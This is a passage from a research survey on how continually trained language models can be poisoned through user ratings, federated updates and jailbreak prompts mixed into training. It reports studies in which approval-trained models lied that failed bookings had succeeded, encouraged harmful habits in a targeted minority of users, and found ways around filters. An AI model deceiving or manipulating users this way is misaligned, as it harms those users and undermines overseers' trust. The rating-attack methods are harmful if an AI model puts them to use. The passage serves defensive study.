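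Giving each user a separate copy of the model may not solve the problem, because operators often want the copies to learn from one another. In federated learning, each device trains its copy on its own data and sends only the changes in the weights to a server. The server averages the changes and sends the merged model back.

*FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) modified Su's attack for this arrangement. Ten devices each adapted to their own unlabelled images. In the attack, five of them were hostile and poisoned half of the images in each of their batches. The table gives accuracy on the honest devices, first with all ten honest and then with five hostile.

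| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Tent, devices never merge | 81.1% → 81.0% | 68.6% → 67.2% |
| Tent, server averages the changes | 81.2% → 78.0% | 68.1% → 55.2% |
| CoTTA, devices never merge | 81.8% → 78.5% | 66.2% → 61.7% |
| CoTTA, server averages the changes | 81.6% → 74.8% | 65.9% → 50.7% |

For Tent, almost all of the loss appeared only when the server merged the copies. The CoTTA figures are harder to interpret, because honest devices lost 3 to 5 points of accuracy even when they never merged and so couldn't receive anything from hostile ones. Part of the loss in the merged CoTTA runs must therefore have some other cause, such as a difference between the groups of devices being averaged. CoTTA was also more vulnerable than Tent here, although it had resisted Su's attack on a single model. Iftee and colleagues suggest that CoTTA was more vulnerable because it updates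 more weights.

They also report that more frequent merging increases the damage. When the number of merging rounds rose from 75 to 1,500, accuracy averaged over all devices' unpoisoned images fell from 78.2% to 71.1% on CIFAR-10-C and from 63.5% to 47.0% on CIFAR-100-C. But they increased the number of rounds by shrinking each device's batch from 200 images to 10. Small batches make the normalisation statistics less reliable and each poisoned image more influential, so the experiment can't separate these effects from the effect of more frequent merging. To do that, they would have to keep the batch size fixed and merge after different numbers of batches.

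### Harmful and harmless prompts among maths questions

In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a language model learns from the answers it gives most often and some of its inputs are harmful requests. They trained five small open models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, on questions from AMC, a US school mathematics competition. When the inputs were only maths questions, the models' compliance with harmful requests hardly changed, with one exception.

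The researchers then added harmful prompts to the maths questions, so that three-eighths of the inputs were harmful. These prompts came from three collections written to get past a model's refusals. After training, the researchers tested each model on other prompts from the same collection, and a separate safety model judged the responses. The table shows the share of harmful responses before and after training.

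| Model | JailbreakV-28k | WildJailbreak | Llama artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion weights | 27% → 5% | 41% → 3% | 74% → 0% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 22% → 10% | 36% → 2% | 82% → 94% |
| Llama, 1 billion | 9% → 2% | 6% → 1% | 18% → 0% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 5% → 1% | 35% → 16% | 8% → 0% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 1% → 1% | 3% → 0% | 90% → 88% |

Harmful responses became rarer in 13 of the 15 cases. They became more common in one, where the share of prompts the model complied with rose from 82% to 94%. Khattar and colleagues conclude that training strengthens whichever behaviour is more common at the start. The three cases in which the model initially complied with most prompts fit this conclusion less well, because compliance rose in only one of them. It barely changed in another and fell from 74% to zero in the third.

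Their account of why refusals gain more also helps explain the case that fell to zero. The system was built for maths, so it treats the last token of each response as the answer, and the "majority" answer is the most common last token. A minority behaviour can therefore win if its endings are uniform enough. Refusals tend to end in the same few words, while harmful responses end in many different ways. Suppose 16 of 64 responses are refusals that end identically, and the other 48 comply, with no more than five sharing any one ending. The system would reward the refusals, even though they are only a quarter of the responses.

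Incidental formatting therefore determined much of the outcome. A system that compared the meaning of whole responses might count the 48 responses as agreeing, and the same prompts could then make the model more harmful.

When the researchers instead added 50 ordinary, harmless instructions to the maths questions, the effect reversed, and harmful responses on JailbreakV-28k rose in all five models, by 2 to 16 percentage points. The largest rise, from 4% to 20%, was in the Llama model with 3 billion weights. Khattar and colleagues suggest that the training rewarded following instructions in general, including harmful ones. They did not test this explanation separately, but it is consistent with the update rule, under which training on one input should also affect responses to related inputs. Users could therefore weaken a model's refusals unintentionally, just by asking for ordinary help.

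Models trained with either kind of prompt mixed in did worse at maths than models trained on maths alone. The 3-billion Llama model's accuracy was 22.0% before training and 31.5% after training on maths questions only. With JailbreakV-28k prompts mixed in, it was 18.1%, and with harmless instructions 16.9%, both lower than before training. The mixed runs had 350 steps instead of 250, so the lower accuracy didn't come from seeing fewer maths questions. With harmful prompts, the Llama models ended below their untrained accuracy in eight of nine cases, while the Qwen models always stayed above theirs.

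Stock phrases may explain this. In the training logs, models began to reuse them whatever the question, and one often replied that "this is a classic problem, and the answer is 0". A stock reply is easy to repeat across 64 attempts, so it wins votes in the same way a refusal does.

Some of the smaller differences may be noise, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy after training on maths alone is 14.0% in one comparison and 11.0% in another. The set-up also makes the effects larger than they would be in a live service. Each mixed set had only about 130 prompts, so the system trained on each prompt around 20 times, and it had no penalty for moving far from the original model.

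Khattar and colleagues tried to limit learning to maths by giving no reward unless the winning answer was a number. With JailbreakV-28k prompts and the smallest Qwen model, this prevented the rise in refusals and the loss of maths accuracy. It failed on inputs that drew out a harmful response and a number together, because the filter checks only whether the final answer is a number. The filter would also be little use for a system like CodeBot, whose answers are mostly code and explanations.

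## Experiments with language models trained on hostile user ratings

A model that learns from its own most common answers can only strengthen tendencies it already has. Ratings give users more direct influence, because each thumbs-up or thumbs-down indicates whether a particular answer should become more or less likely.

Each time a user clicks a rating, the service can store the prompt, the model's answer and the rating for periodic retraining. How much one record changes the model depends on the loss function.

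### From a click to a change in the weights

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO, which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues introduced in *KTO* (2024), works directly on single ratings. For each rated answer it computes

loss = 1 − σ(f × β × (r − z₀))

The value f is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. To get r, the system divides the probability that the model now gives this answer by the probability that a frozen copy saved before training gives it, then takes the logarithm. The baseline z₀ measures how far the whole model has drifted from that copy. The constant β, often 0.1, sets how quickly the loss levels off.

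One gradient step then changes the weights by

Δw = η × f × β × s(1 − s) × ∇log π

where π is the model's probability of giving the rated answer and s is σ(β(r − z₀)). The factor s(1 − s) starts at its maximum of 0.25 and shrinks as r moves far from the baseline in either direction.

Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this helps with mislabelled data, because KTO gives little weight to ratings that are very hard to fit. But it offers little protection against a new lie. Before training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so r is 0 for every answer, however implausible, and the lie gets full weight.

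Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, needs pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, define its loss as

loss = −log σ(β × (r of preferred answer − r of rejected answer))

A DPO gradient step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The step is larger when the model's r values rank the rejected answer higher, so DPO makes its largest updates on the ratings that have little effect under KTO.

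### Why ratings seemed safe

Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, a paper they later revised, list the usual reasons for trusting this kind of data:

- Many users' ratings dilute any one person's.
- Preference tuning changes a model's tone, style and readiness to refuse, but not its knowledge.
- Users of a hosted model can rate its answers but can't write them.

In most earlier attacks, the attacker could do more than rate the model's answers. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, made models mention a chosen person or product favourably or unfavourably by adding poisoned pairs equal to 1 to 5% of the original dataset. Their attacker supplied both the answers and the preferences, which is possible with a public dataset but not for a user who can only click one of two rating buttons.

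In Hilel and colleagues' experiments, the attacker is an ordinary chatbot customer who chooses prompts and rates responses but has no access to the weights or the training data. The attacker tries to make the retrained model give a false answer when someone else asks a plain question.

The model could take too long to make the false claim unprompted, so the attacker writes prompts that make it about equally likely to give the false answer or a normal one. The attacker upvotes the false answer when it appears and downvotes the normal one, then relies on the retrained model to apply the same preference to similar prompts from other people.

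### Why the model has to be undecided

The attacker aims for even odds because of the loss functions. Suppose CodeBot recommends one of two libraries for reading dates, A or B. It recommends B with probability p, and a single weight equals the log-odds of B. The slope of log p with respect to that weight is 1 − p, so a thumbs-up for B moves the weight by an amount proportional to 1 − p. Likewise, a thumbs-down for A moves it in the same direction by an amount proportional to p.

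The attacker sees B with probability p and A with probability 1 − p. At the start of training, the average push per rating is therefore proportional to

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

This is 0.5 when CodeBot is evenly split but only about 0.02 when p is 1% or 99%, so a rating has about 25 times as much effect when CodeBot is undecided. If CodeBot recommends B almost every time, ratings have little left to reinforce, and if it almost never does, the attacker has hardly any B answers to upvote. Downvoting A instead doesn't help the attacker much in a real model, because the lost probability can go to any of thousands of other answers.

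DPO gives the same formula for a different reason. With two libraries, the initial push from a pair doesn't depend on p. But a pair is useful only if CodeBot gave one answer of each kind, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p) if the two attempts are independent.

### What the attack achieved

Hilel and colleagues used KTO to train Zephyr-7B-beta, an open language model with 7 billion weights. Their basic training set had 2,000 examples, of which 10% were poisoned and the rest came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers. They tried to teach the model three kinds of false or harmful content: facts about invented animals such as the "wag", fake financial news, and code that skips a security check when it contacts a cryptocurrency exchange.

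In the first experiment, the attacker had privileged access and could write the answers itself. The trained model then preferred the false statement about the invented animals on 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave poisoned answers to 93% of open questions. Its score on a short test of general knowledge fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. Rating data can therefore teach a model new "facts", and a general test may not reveal the change.

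These figures are an upper bound. The next table gives the multiple-choice results for an attacker who could only write prompts and rate answers.

| Content | Poisoned examples | Poisoned choices without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | 200 of 2,000 | 5% | 51% |
| Invented animals, with the target question added to the attacker's prompts | 200 of 2,000 | 5% | 65% |
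| Financial news | 1,000 of 3,000 | 27% | 85% |
| Financial news | 1,000 of 11,000 | 32% | 73% |
| Insecure code | 2,000 of 5,000 | 0–3% | 53% |

The revised paper reports a figure of 60% for code. Adding the target question helped the attacker, as the overlap formula would predict, because it made the attacker's prompts more similar to other users' prompts. The news figures are averages over 240 training runs, 60 for each of four stories. Their baseline was high because this small model often chose the false headline without any poisoning.

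On open questions, the ordinary user's attack mostly failed. The model usually went back to its normal answers, and even when 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were poisoned, only 16% of its answers were. GPT-4o, a larger language model, judged the answers and counted those that showed indirect signs of the false claim as well as those that repeated it outright. To stop the model from collapsing in these tests, Hilel and colleagues used a fifth of the usual step size and three passes through the data, so the two kinds of test aren't strictly comparable.

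The gap arises because the multiple-choice test counts the model as poisoned if it gives the false sentence a higher probability than one particular normal sentence. Suppose CodeBot would write the false sentence 3% of the time, the normal one 2% of the time, and something else 95% of the time. It fails the multiple-choice question, but someone who asks an open question will see the false sentence only 3% of the time. Most people ask chatbots open questions, so the 16% is a better measure of what they would notice than the 51% or 65%.

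*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a similar gap with DPO after training a Pythia model and a Qwen model on conversations in which 10% of the preference pairs were poisoned. After training, the models preferred the attacker's answer on 98.7% and 99.6% of the poisoned training pairs, up from 6.5% and 1.3%. On new prompts, however, the attack succeeded only 30% of the time for Pythia and 7% for Qwen. The suggested explanation is that DPO only trains a model to rank the poisoned answer above the alternative, which doesn't require making the model likely to produce it. Unlike in Hilel's experiment, the attacker poisoned the dataset directly, so this isn't a replication.

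Hilel and colleagues also tried DPO, and their attack succeeded no more than 11% of the time. They matched the settings to the KTO runs as closely as they could, but according to Ethayarajh and colleagues, the best step size for KTO is 2 to 10 times that for DPO. The comparison shows that the strong results depend on the training recipe, but not that DPO is safe.

### How much the other users dilute an attack

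In the news experiments, increasing the ordinary examples from 2,000 to 10,000 cut the attacker's share of the examples from 33% to 9%, but the attack's success rate fell only from 85% to 73%. Hilel and colleagues report success rates of 75 to 87% with 250 to 1,000 poisoned examples, although their 73% result falls just below that range. One person could submit the few hundred ratings required for such an attack.

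Adding ordinary examples only weakly diluted the effect of the poisoned ones, partly because training adds up the contributions of individual examples. Hilel and colleagues averaged the gradient over batches of 33 examples and went through the data once. In plain gradient descent, each poisoned example then contributes one thirty-third of a step, whether the dataset contains 2,000 ordinary examples or 10,000. More ordinary examples spread these contributions over more updates without making them smaller. Larger batches shrink each contribution, unless the developer raises the step size to match. In pretraining too, the number of poisoned documents can matter more than their share of the data.

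Ordinary ratings can also cancel an attack, but only if they bear on the same question. Ethayarajh and colleagues work out what happens when raters disagree about two answers, A and B, to one prompt. If a share q of the comparisons favour A, the weights that minimise the DPO loss satisfy

odds of A over B = (q/(1 − q))^(1/β) × original odds

With β = 0.1, a 60% majority for A multiplies A's odds over B by about 58. If the honest raters all disagree with an attacker, the odds of the attacker's preferred answer therefore fall by that factor when the attacker supplies 40% of the comparisons on a question, and rise by the same factor at 60%. A majority can still fail if the model initially favours the other answer strongly enough. If it originally favoured B by 100 to 1, a 60% majority for A would leave B ahead. With KTO, each update favours the majority as long as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings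 carry equal weight.

Ratings of other questions don't appear in this formula. An attacker who supplies 10% of all ratings may supply 100% of those about wags, leaving no honest ratings to counteract them. Dilution therefore protects popular subjects much better than obscure ones.

Using UltraFeedback may have made dilution look weaker than it would be after deployment. Zephyr had already trained on this dataset, and Hilel and colleagues expected it to have little further effect on the model's behaviour. New ratings from real users would probably change the weights more, which could weaken the attack or happen to reinforce it.

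Honest raters aren't fully independent either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that paid raters who share working conditions may also share errors, which reduces the effective number of raters. A standard formula puts that number at

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

for n raters whose judgements have a correlation of ρ. With a correlation of only 0.05, a thousand raters average out chance errors about as well as 20 independent ones.

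### A separate reward model and several signals

Hilel and colleagues trained the language model directly on the ratings. Many developers instead train a reward model to predict ratings, use it to score new answers from the language model, and reinforce the answers that score well.

Meta has described such a system for its Meta AI chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users can attach to an answer. They combined its score with rewards for helpfulness and safety, both based on expert annotators' judgements. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while Love had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version.

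This arrangement makes Hilel's attack harder in at least one way. In Meta's system, the language model generated four answers to each prompt and learned from the best-scoring one. If a false claim appears in one answer in a thousand, it will be among the four about 0.4% of the time, and the reward model can't favour an answer that the language model didn't generate. In KTO, by contrast, the attacker's upvoted answer is a training example. The protection would be weaker if the training prompts included the attacker's own, and Meta did draw its prompts for the Love reward from real conversations.

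People also have more influence when they use a rare reaction. Only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages received a Love reaction, so Han and colleagues raised the share to 10% in their training set of a million answers. If the 100,000 loved answers were all different, they came from roughly 100 million messages. A thousand hostile Love reactions would then make up 1% of the positive examples, although they came from only one message in 100,000.

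Han and colleagues knew that some reactions were adversarial but kept them. The Love model sometimes gave justified refusals low scores, because people rarely react warmly to being refused. Filtering the training data with a small safety classifier helped only marginally, so the team dropped major filtering and relied on the safety reward to offset the bias. That reward targets dangerous answers and would not obviously penalize a false statement about an animal or an interest rate. The Love model was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones. It could therefore fail to penalize a false statement, but this weakness also suggests that it had learned mostly about tone, which would make it hard to use for teaching a specific false fact.

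Habits shared by many users did affect the model. Users often sent hearts at the end of a chat, and the version with the highest Love weight used the word "bye" in 2.8% of its answers, up from 0.72%. It sometimes said goodbye repeatedly in the middle of a conversation. As with GPT-4o in 2025, the influence came from what ordinary users liked, not from an attack.

An attacker who can alter the reward model's training labels can still poison it. *SAFER* (2025) flipped between 0.5% and 5% of preference labels, which made reward models worse at judging safety but largely preserved their ability to judge ordinary chat. It chose the labels by examining features inside the model, which a customer can't do. The certificates that limit such damage cover only a reward model with 31 weights.

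Some newer methods let users give feedback in writing, not just through ratings. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) treats the user's next message as a hint about what the previous answer should have been, and uses it to train the model token by token. Irrelevant messages have little effect, but the paper acknowledges that the method can't by itself tell a benign signal from an adversarial one. An attacker can also put far more information into a sentence than into a thumbs-up. A program can instead compute the reward, for instance by running CodeBot's code against a set of tests, so there are no user ratings to poison.

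### Filters and coordinated raters

Hilel and colleagues acknowledge that companies may already have filters that stop their attack, and say they contacted major providers about it. Their simplest prompts would be fairly easy to spot because they contain the text of the answer that the attacker then upvotes. A filter could discard ratings whenever the prompt dictates the answer, but it would also discard some honest ratings, such as a thumbs-up from someone who asked for a sentence to be copied into a table. An attacker could also look for less obvious wording to avoid the filter.

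Another approach changes the training loss. *TPO* (2026) compares versions of DPO designed to tolerate bad labels. It uses a model with half a billion weights and swaps the preferred and rejected answers in 10 to 40% of training pairs. One version, rDPO, corrects for an assumed rate of wrong labels. Such corrections suit errors scattered among many correct labels on similar prompts, and are much less suited to cases where all the ratings on a topic come from the attacker.

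Developers can also estimate how each training example affects the model's performance on trusted data, and remove the harmful ones. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) found this promising for noisy ratings, but tested it on only one small dataset because the calculation required so much computation. Attackers can use similar mathematics. *DPOison-VL* (2026), which studies models that handle images and text, scores candidate pairs by how far one training step on each would push the model towards the attacker's goal. These scores use the overlap formula again, and they let the attacker pick pairs that filters struggle to distinguish from clean ones. The attacker needs a model to calculate them.

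Removing unreliable raters can also change the overall results. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) dropped the annotators who gave the most inconsistent answers. This reversed the majority's judgment of whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Those annotators weren't necessarily hostile or careless. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often have no settled opinion on such questions, so a filter that treats inconsistency as a sign of bad faith would exclude many sincere users.

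Consistent raters can also be a problem if they coordinate. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) studied LMArena, a site that ranks language models by users' votes between pairs of answers. The study looked for the language in which a chosen model ranked highest against its rivals, then added up to 10,000 votes in that language, about 10% of the dataset. The added votes were copies of real ones. A filter that checked votes one at a time would find nothing false, because the manipulation was entirely in which prompts the voters chose.

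The same tactic could work on a model that learns from ratings. A group could rate CodeBot honestly, but only on tasks where the group's favourite library is the best choice. The operator would have to look across accounts to detect this, checking for patterns such as unusually many ratings on one topic or many ratings arriving together. But a popular new library, or a class of students working through the same exercise, would produce much the same pattern.

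## Simulations of learning from ordinary users over time

Users can make a model behave worse without giving the deliberately false ratings that Hilel and colleagues studied. People thank an assistant for trying, approve work they can't check, and like answers that agree with them. These habits do little harm in a single conversation, but a model that keeps training on such reactions can get worse at its job or learn to manipulate users. The evidence for both effects comes mainly from simulations.

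### A model that learned from polite thanks

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) simulated an assistant that works by day and trains at night. The assistant was a Qwen3 language model with 0.6 or 1.7 billion weights, small enough to run on a phone or laptop. Training changed only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model. Kongsilp ran 127 simulations, called "lives" in the paper, some of which lasted a year.

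Most runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop. Each day the assistant worked through 30 shopping requests, and each attempt ended with a purchase or after 15 steps. A simulated customer reacted to the result. A judge then chose which attempts to learn from, and overnight the system trained the adapter to make those attempts more likely. The table compares five versions of this loop. The score, which started at about 13 out of 100, measures how well purchases matched the requests on 50 separate test tasks.

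| Judge | What the judge uses | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | WebShop's own score for the purchase | 63.2 |
| Stated verdict | The kind of reaction the customer gave, read without error | 41.6 |
| The assistant itself | Its own steps and purchase | 27.0 |
| The assistant, hearing the customer | Its own steps and purchase, and the customer's words | 23.1 |
| No judge and no training | – | 14.2 |

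No deployed system has access to every true outcome or interprets every reaction correctly. When the assistant judged itself, its score rose to about 55 by day 7 and then fell. Its score also fell when it heard the customer, peaking at 52 around day 6 and ending at 5 in five year-long runs. Adapters designed to protect earlier learning didn't stop the decline.

Nearly all the assistant's progress came from learning one simple skill, completing a purchase. Before training, it bought something in only 19% of test tasks. In the runs that collapsed, it had almost stopped buying.

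Kongsilp then built a separate model to score the assistant from customers' reactions, and kept its weights fixed so that the assistant couldn't change the model that scored it. The first version did fairly well with customers who reacted plainly. The second version was tested on customers designed to react more like real people. When the assistant bought nothing, about half of them gave up, often politely. One wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me" and left, and the scoring model gave the failed attempt its top score.

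In three of the five runs with this version, the model learned from between one and three such give-ups on the first night. Scores in those runs fell to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered. The other two runs reached 55 and 57.

A rough calculation shows why the first night was so risky. If the untrained assistant buys nothing in about 80% of its 30 attempts, there are about 24 attempts without a purchase, including 12 give-ups, and only six purchases. In a later test, the reader mistook 15.8% of give-ups and polite complaints for success. At that rate, the chance of misreading at least one of 12 give-ups is about 87%. A third version of the reader misread only 1.0%, which lowers the chance to about 11%. With so few purchases to learn from, one misread give-up could make up most of the first night's training.

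A collapse also sustains itself. Let s be the share of attempts that succeed, a the share of successes the judge accepts, and b the share of failures it accepts. Then

share of failures among lessons = (1 − s)b / (sa + (1 − s)b)

Suppose CodeBot's judge accepts 10% of its successes and 2% of its failures. When CodeBot succeeds half the time, about 17% of its lessons are failures. If its success rate falls to 10%, failures make up 64% of the lessons, even though the judge is as accurate as before. In Kongsilp's three collapsed runs, failures made up 96 to 100% of the lessons.

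Among the 97 two-week runs that learned at least once, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to finish with lower scores. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean they always did. Kongsilp notes that this figure is partly circular, because a collapsed assistant can supply only failures.

Comparing the runs on the first night is fairer, because they all started at about the same level. Of the 20 runs that used a reaction reader, seven learned from a failure that night. Six of those seven ended with scores between 0 and 3, while none of the other 13 runs did.

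### Why cleaner lessons still faded

The third version of the reader first checked whether a reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and the assistant learned only from reactions that were. One of the five runs still collapsed after learning from a single give-up on the first night. The other four scored 53 to 60 on day 14, close to the 63 the assistant reached with the true outcome. But their scores fell to 36–44 by day 30 and 9–22 by day 60, although only 2 to 10% of their lessons were failures.

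Kongsilp does not establish the cause, but the lessons may have been too scarce. Clear approval was rare, so these runs gained about two lessons a day, while runs trained on the true outcome gained about 20. Each night's training used the latest 40 to 50 lessons, so each lesson stayed in use for at least 20 nights instead of two or three. The assistant may have overfitted to the details of a few old purchases and lost the general routine.

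Kongsilp doubts that scarcity alone explains the decline, because some earlier runs kept their gains with seven lessons or fewer. But those runs stopped on day 14, about when the decline began, so they don't rule out scarcity as the only cause.

The runs also differed in whether the assistant could retry after a rejected attempt. Every judge except the true outcome allowed this, and if the retry succeeded, the system also trained on the comparison between the two attempts. Kongsilp proposes limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day, which would test the scarcity explanation. Allowing the same retries with that judge would test whether they contributed.

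### When customers can't see the result

The simulated shoppers always knew whether a purchase was right. Kongsilp also used τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service task where the assistant changes flight bookings and shop orders in a database that customers never see. These customers often sincerely thanked the assistant after it had used the wrong payment method or broken a rule.

The reader interpreted the customers' thanks correctly, but only 89 of the 444 conversations it accepted had succeeded. In the other 80%, customers had thanked the assistant without knowing it had failed, so a more accurate reader wouldn't have solved the problem.

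After 30 days of this training, the larger model's success rate on test tasks had fallen from 23% to 4%. Training on true outcomes also lowered it, to 13%, but with only three runs of each kind, the difference between 4% and 13% could be chance. The gap was clearer on airline tasks, where the model ended at 35% when trained on true outcomes and 2% when trained on customers' thanks. The smaller model did no worse when trained on customers' thanks than when trained on true outcomes.

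Performance declined even when the models learned from true outcomes, so correct lessons can also do harm. About three-quarters of these lessons came from airline tasks, where the models succeeded most often. The larger model improved on airline tasks but fell from 32% to 10% on phone support, which it never practised. A model that learns only from its successes may get worse at other tasks as it improves at what it already does well.

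### Learning which users to mislead

In Kongsilp's simulations, the main harm was a loss of skill. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that training on simulated ratings could also make a model manipulative. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, and another language model rated its answers on a scale of 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The researchers then used KTO to update the weights and started the next round with the new model.

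Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when users were tempted. When a booking tool failed, it told users the booking had succeeded, because they couldn't see the error and gave bad news low ratings. It also played down the risks of harmful choices when users were unsure, and agreed with extreme political views.

Hilel's attacker had to write prompts that left the model undecided between a true and a false answer. Repeated rounds of training can shift a model without such prompts. If a slightly more indulgent answer gets a higher rating, training makes the model slightly more indulgent, and the next round starts from that model.

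Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of users easy to sway in the conversations about harmful habits. These users gave high ratings when the model approved of the habit, while the others preferred honest advice. A stored profile gave clues about each user, such as a description of them as easily influenced. The model learned to encourage the harmful habits of the 2% and continued to give everyone else sound advice. The table shows the average ratings from each group.

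| Users during training | Rating from users who are easy to sway | Rating from other users |
|---|---|---|
| No training on ratings | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| All easy to sway | 8.6 | 1.4 |
| 2% easy to sway | 6.5 | 7.1 |

The other 98% of users didn't weaken the effect much, because their ratings mostly taught the model how to answer people with different profiles. If the model couldn't tell users apart, it would have to treat them all alike, and based on the ratings in the table, approving of harmful habits would raise its average rating only if more than about 55% of users were easy to sway. When it can tell them apart, it can get higher ratings by misleading even a very small group.

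In further tests with equal numbers of users who were easy to sway and users who were not, the model learned to target users based on a clue as trivial as a profile that mentioned liking red. When users' opening messages were very similar or identical, it used their later replies to tell the two types apart. It then gave harmful answers in 75% of conversations with users who were easy to sway and in 20% of conversations with the others. Some users therefore received worse answers because of how a different group had rated the model.

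### Remedies that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though they did improve the model's results on standard tests. In a test of toxic language, the model produced a toxic completion for 12% of prompts before any training on ratings, and for 4% after training on ratings and safety examples together. The model still encouraged harmful habits, but an operator who relied on the test would think it had become safer.

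The model that targeted 2% of users also did no worse on tests of toxicity and flattery than it had before training. General tests don't contain the profiles that trigger the harmful answers.

The other remedy used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the conversations about habits and politics, the filter caught most of the harmful examples, but the model still learned the behaviour from borderline ones. This fits the overlap formula. If a mildly indulgent answer receives a higher reward than an honest one, training on it can also raise the probability of similar but more indulgent answers.

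In the booking conversations, filtering could stop the model from lying about the booking, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking. After one tool failure, it told someone planning to visit a film festival that reading subtitles could be tiring. The filter missed many answers like this, although its instructions included a specific warning about hidden errors.

Training on approval doesn't always make a model less honest. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social-media readers. In one set of runs, the share of social-media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for the Qwen model but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for the Llama model. Misleading claims in sales pitches became more common for both models.

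### What real conversations can teach a model

People's reactions also contain useful corrections. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied two public collections of real conversations, LMSYS and WildChat. In a sample of 109 conversations, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, such as a correction or a rephrased request. Praise was rare, and the prompts that led to it were slightly more toxic than average, partly because users tended to praise models for answering requests the models should have refused.

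Liu and colleagues then trained two open models with KTO on answers that users had praised or criticised. Mistral-7B improved on MT-Bench, a set of short questions written for testing. Vicuna-7B hardly changed on MT-Bench, but its score on WildBench, which contains longer questions from real users, fell from 26.0 to 21.3 after training on LMSYS data and to 24.3 after training on WildChat data.

They also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite criticised answers and trained models on the new versions. With WildChat data, Vicuna scored 6.9 on MT-Bench when GPT-4o-mini was shown the user's complaint, and 6.4 when it wasn't. But showing the complaint lowered Vicuna's WildBench score from 28.0 to 23.4.

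Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that automatic judges make feedback look less useful than it is. They had two models revise answers from real conversations, with and without the user's complaint. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it. The smaller model fixed it in 53% and 26% of cases, respectively.

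A separate language model then compared the two revisions. When only the revision based on the complaint had fixed the problem, this judge preferred it just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. It often favoured changes in style over corrections to the content.

These figures for real conversations are uncertain, because another language model decided whether each problem had been fixed, and its decisions agreed only weakly with a human annotator's. Agreement was much better when the researchers inserted the errors themselves. In that test, complaints raised the larger model's success rate from 86% to 96% and the smaller one's from 43% to 78%. The study tested revisions of single answers, not training, so it shows that complaints contain useful information but not that a model can safely keep learning from them.

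Don-Yehiya and colleagues also had to decide which complaints should affect other people's answers, and their filter selected only 48% of them. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is expressing a personal preference. If a shared model trains on that correction, other people may get vegan recipes they didn't ask for.

A language model used to filter training data can therefore make two kinds of error. Such filters missed subtle manipulation in Williams's experiments, and the judge in this study often failed to recognise genuine corrections.

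### What simulated users can't establish

The simulations show how learning from ordinary reactions can go wrong, but not how often it does. Kongsilp set how often customers would give up politely. Williams and colleagues made the booking tool fail every time and harmful choices consistently lead to good experiences. They describe these conditions as somewhat unrealistic and say that only experiments in real use could measure how common the behaviour is. Such experiments would be expensive and could harm the people taking part.

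Simulated users also behave differently from real ones. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people carry out 165 customer-service tasks and compared them with 31 language models playing the same customers. The models were more cooperative, gave more information at once and complained less about mistakes. They also gave higher ratings; GPT-5.1, for example, overrated the assistant by 18% of the scale. On a 100-point index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7.

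*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an assistant's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. The simulated users matched speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English especially poorly, so a simulation could miss problems that affect these groups most. *UserProxyBench* (2026) notes that developers have begun using simulated users to train models as well as test them, so these differences could also affect how a model learns.

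A thousand simulated users may provide little more variety than one if the same language model plays all of them, because they are likely to share its blind spots even when their profiles differ. In the formula for the effective number of raters, this corresponds to a high correlation ρ. The trained model may then learn to please that language model instead of people in general. El and Zou found that the training carried over somewhat to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons. This test covered only one model and one task, and the result doesn't show whether misleading claims made the descriptions more appealing.

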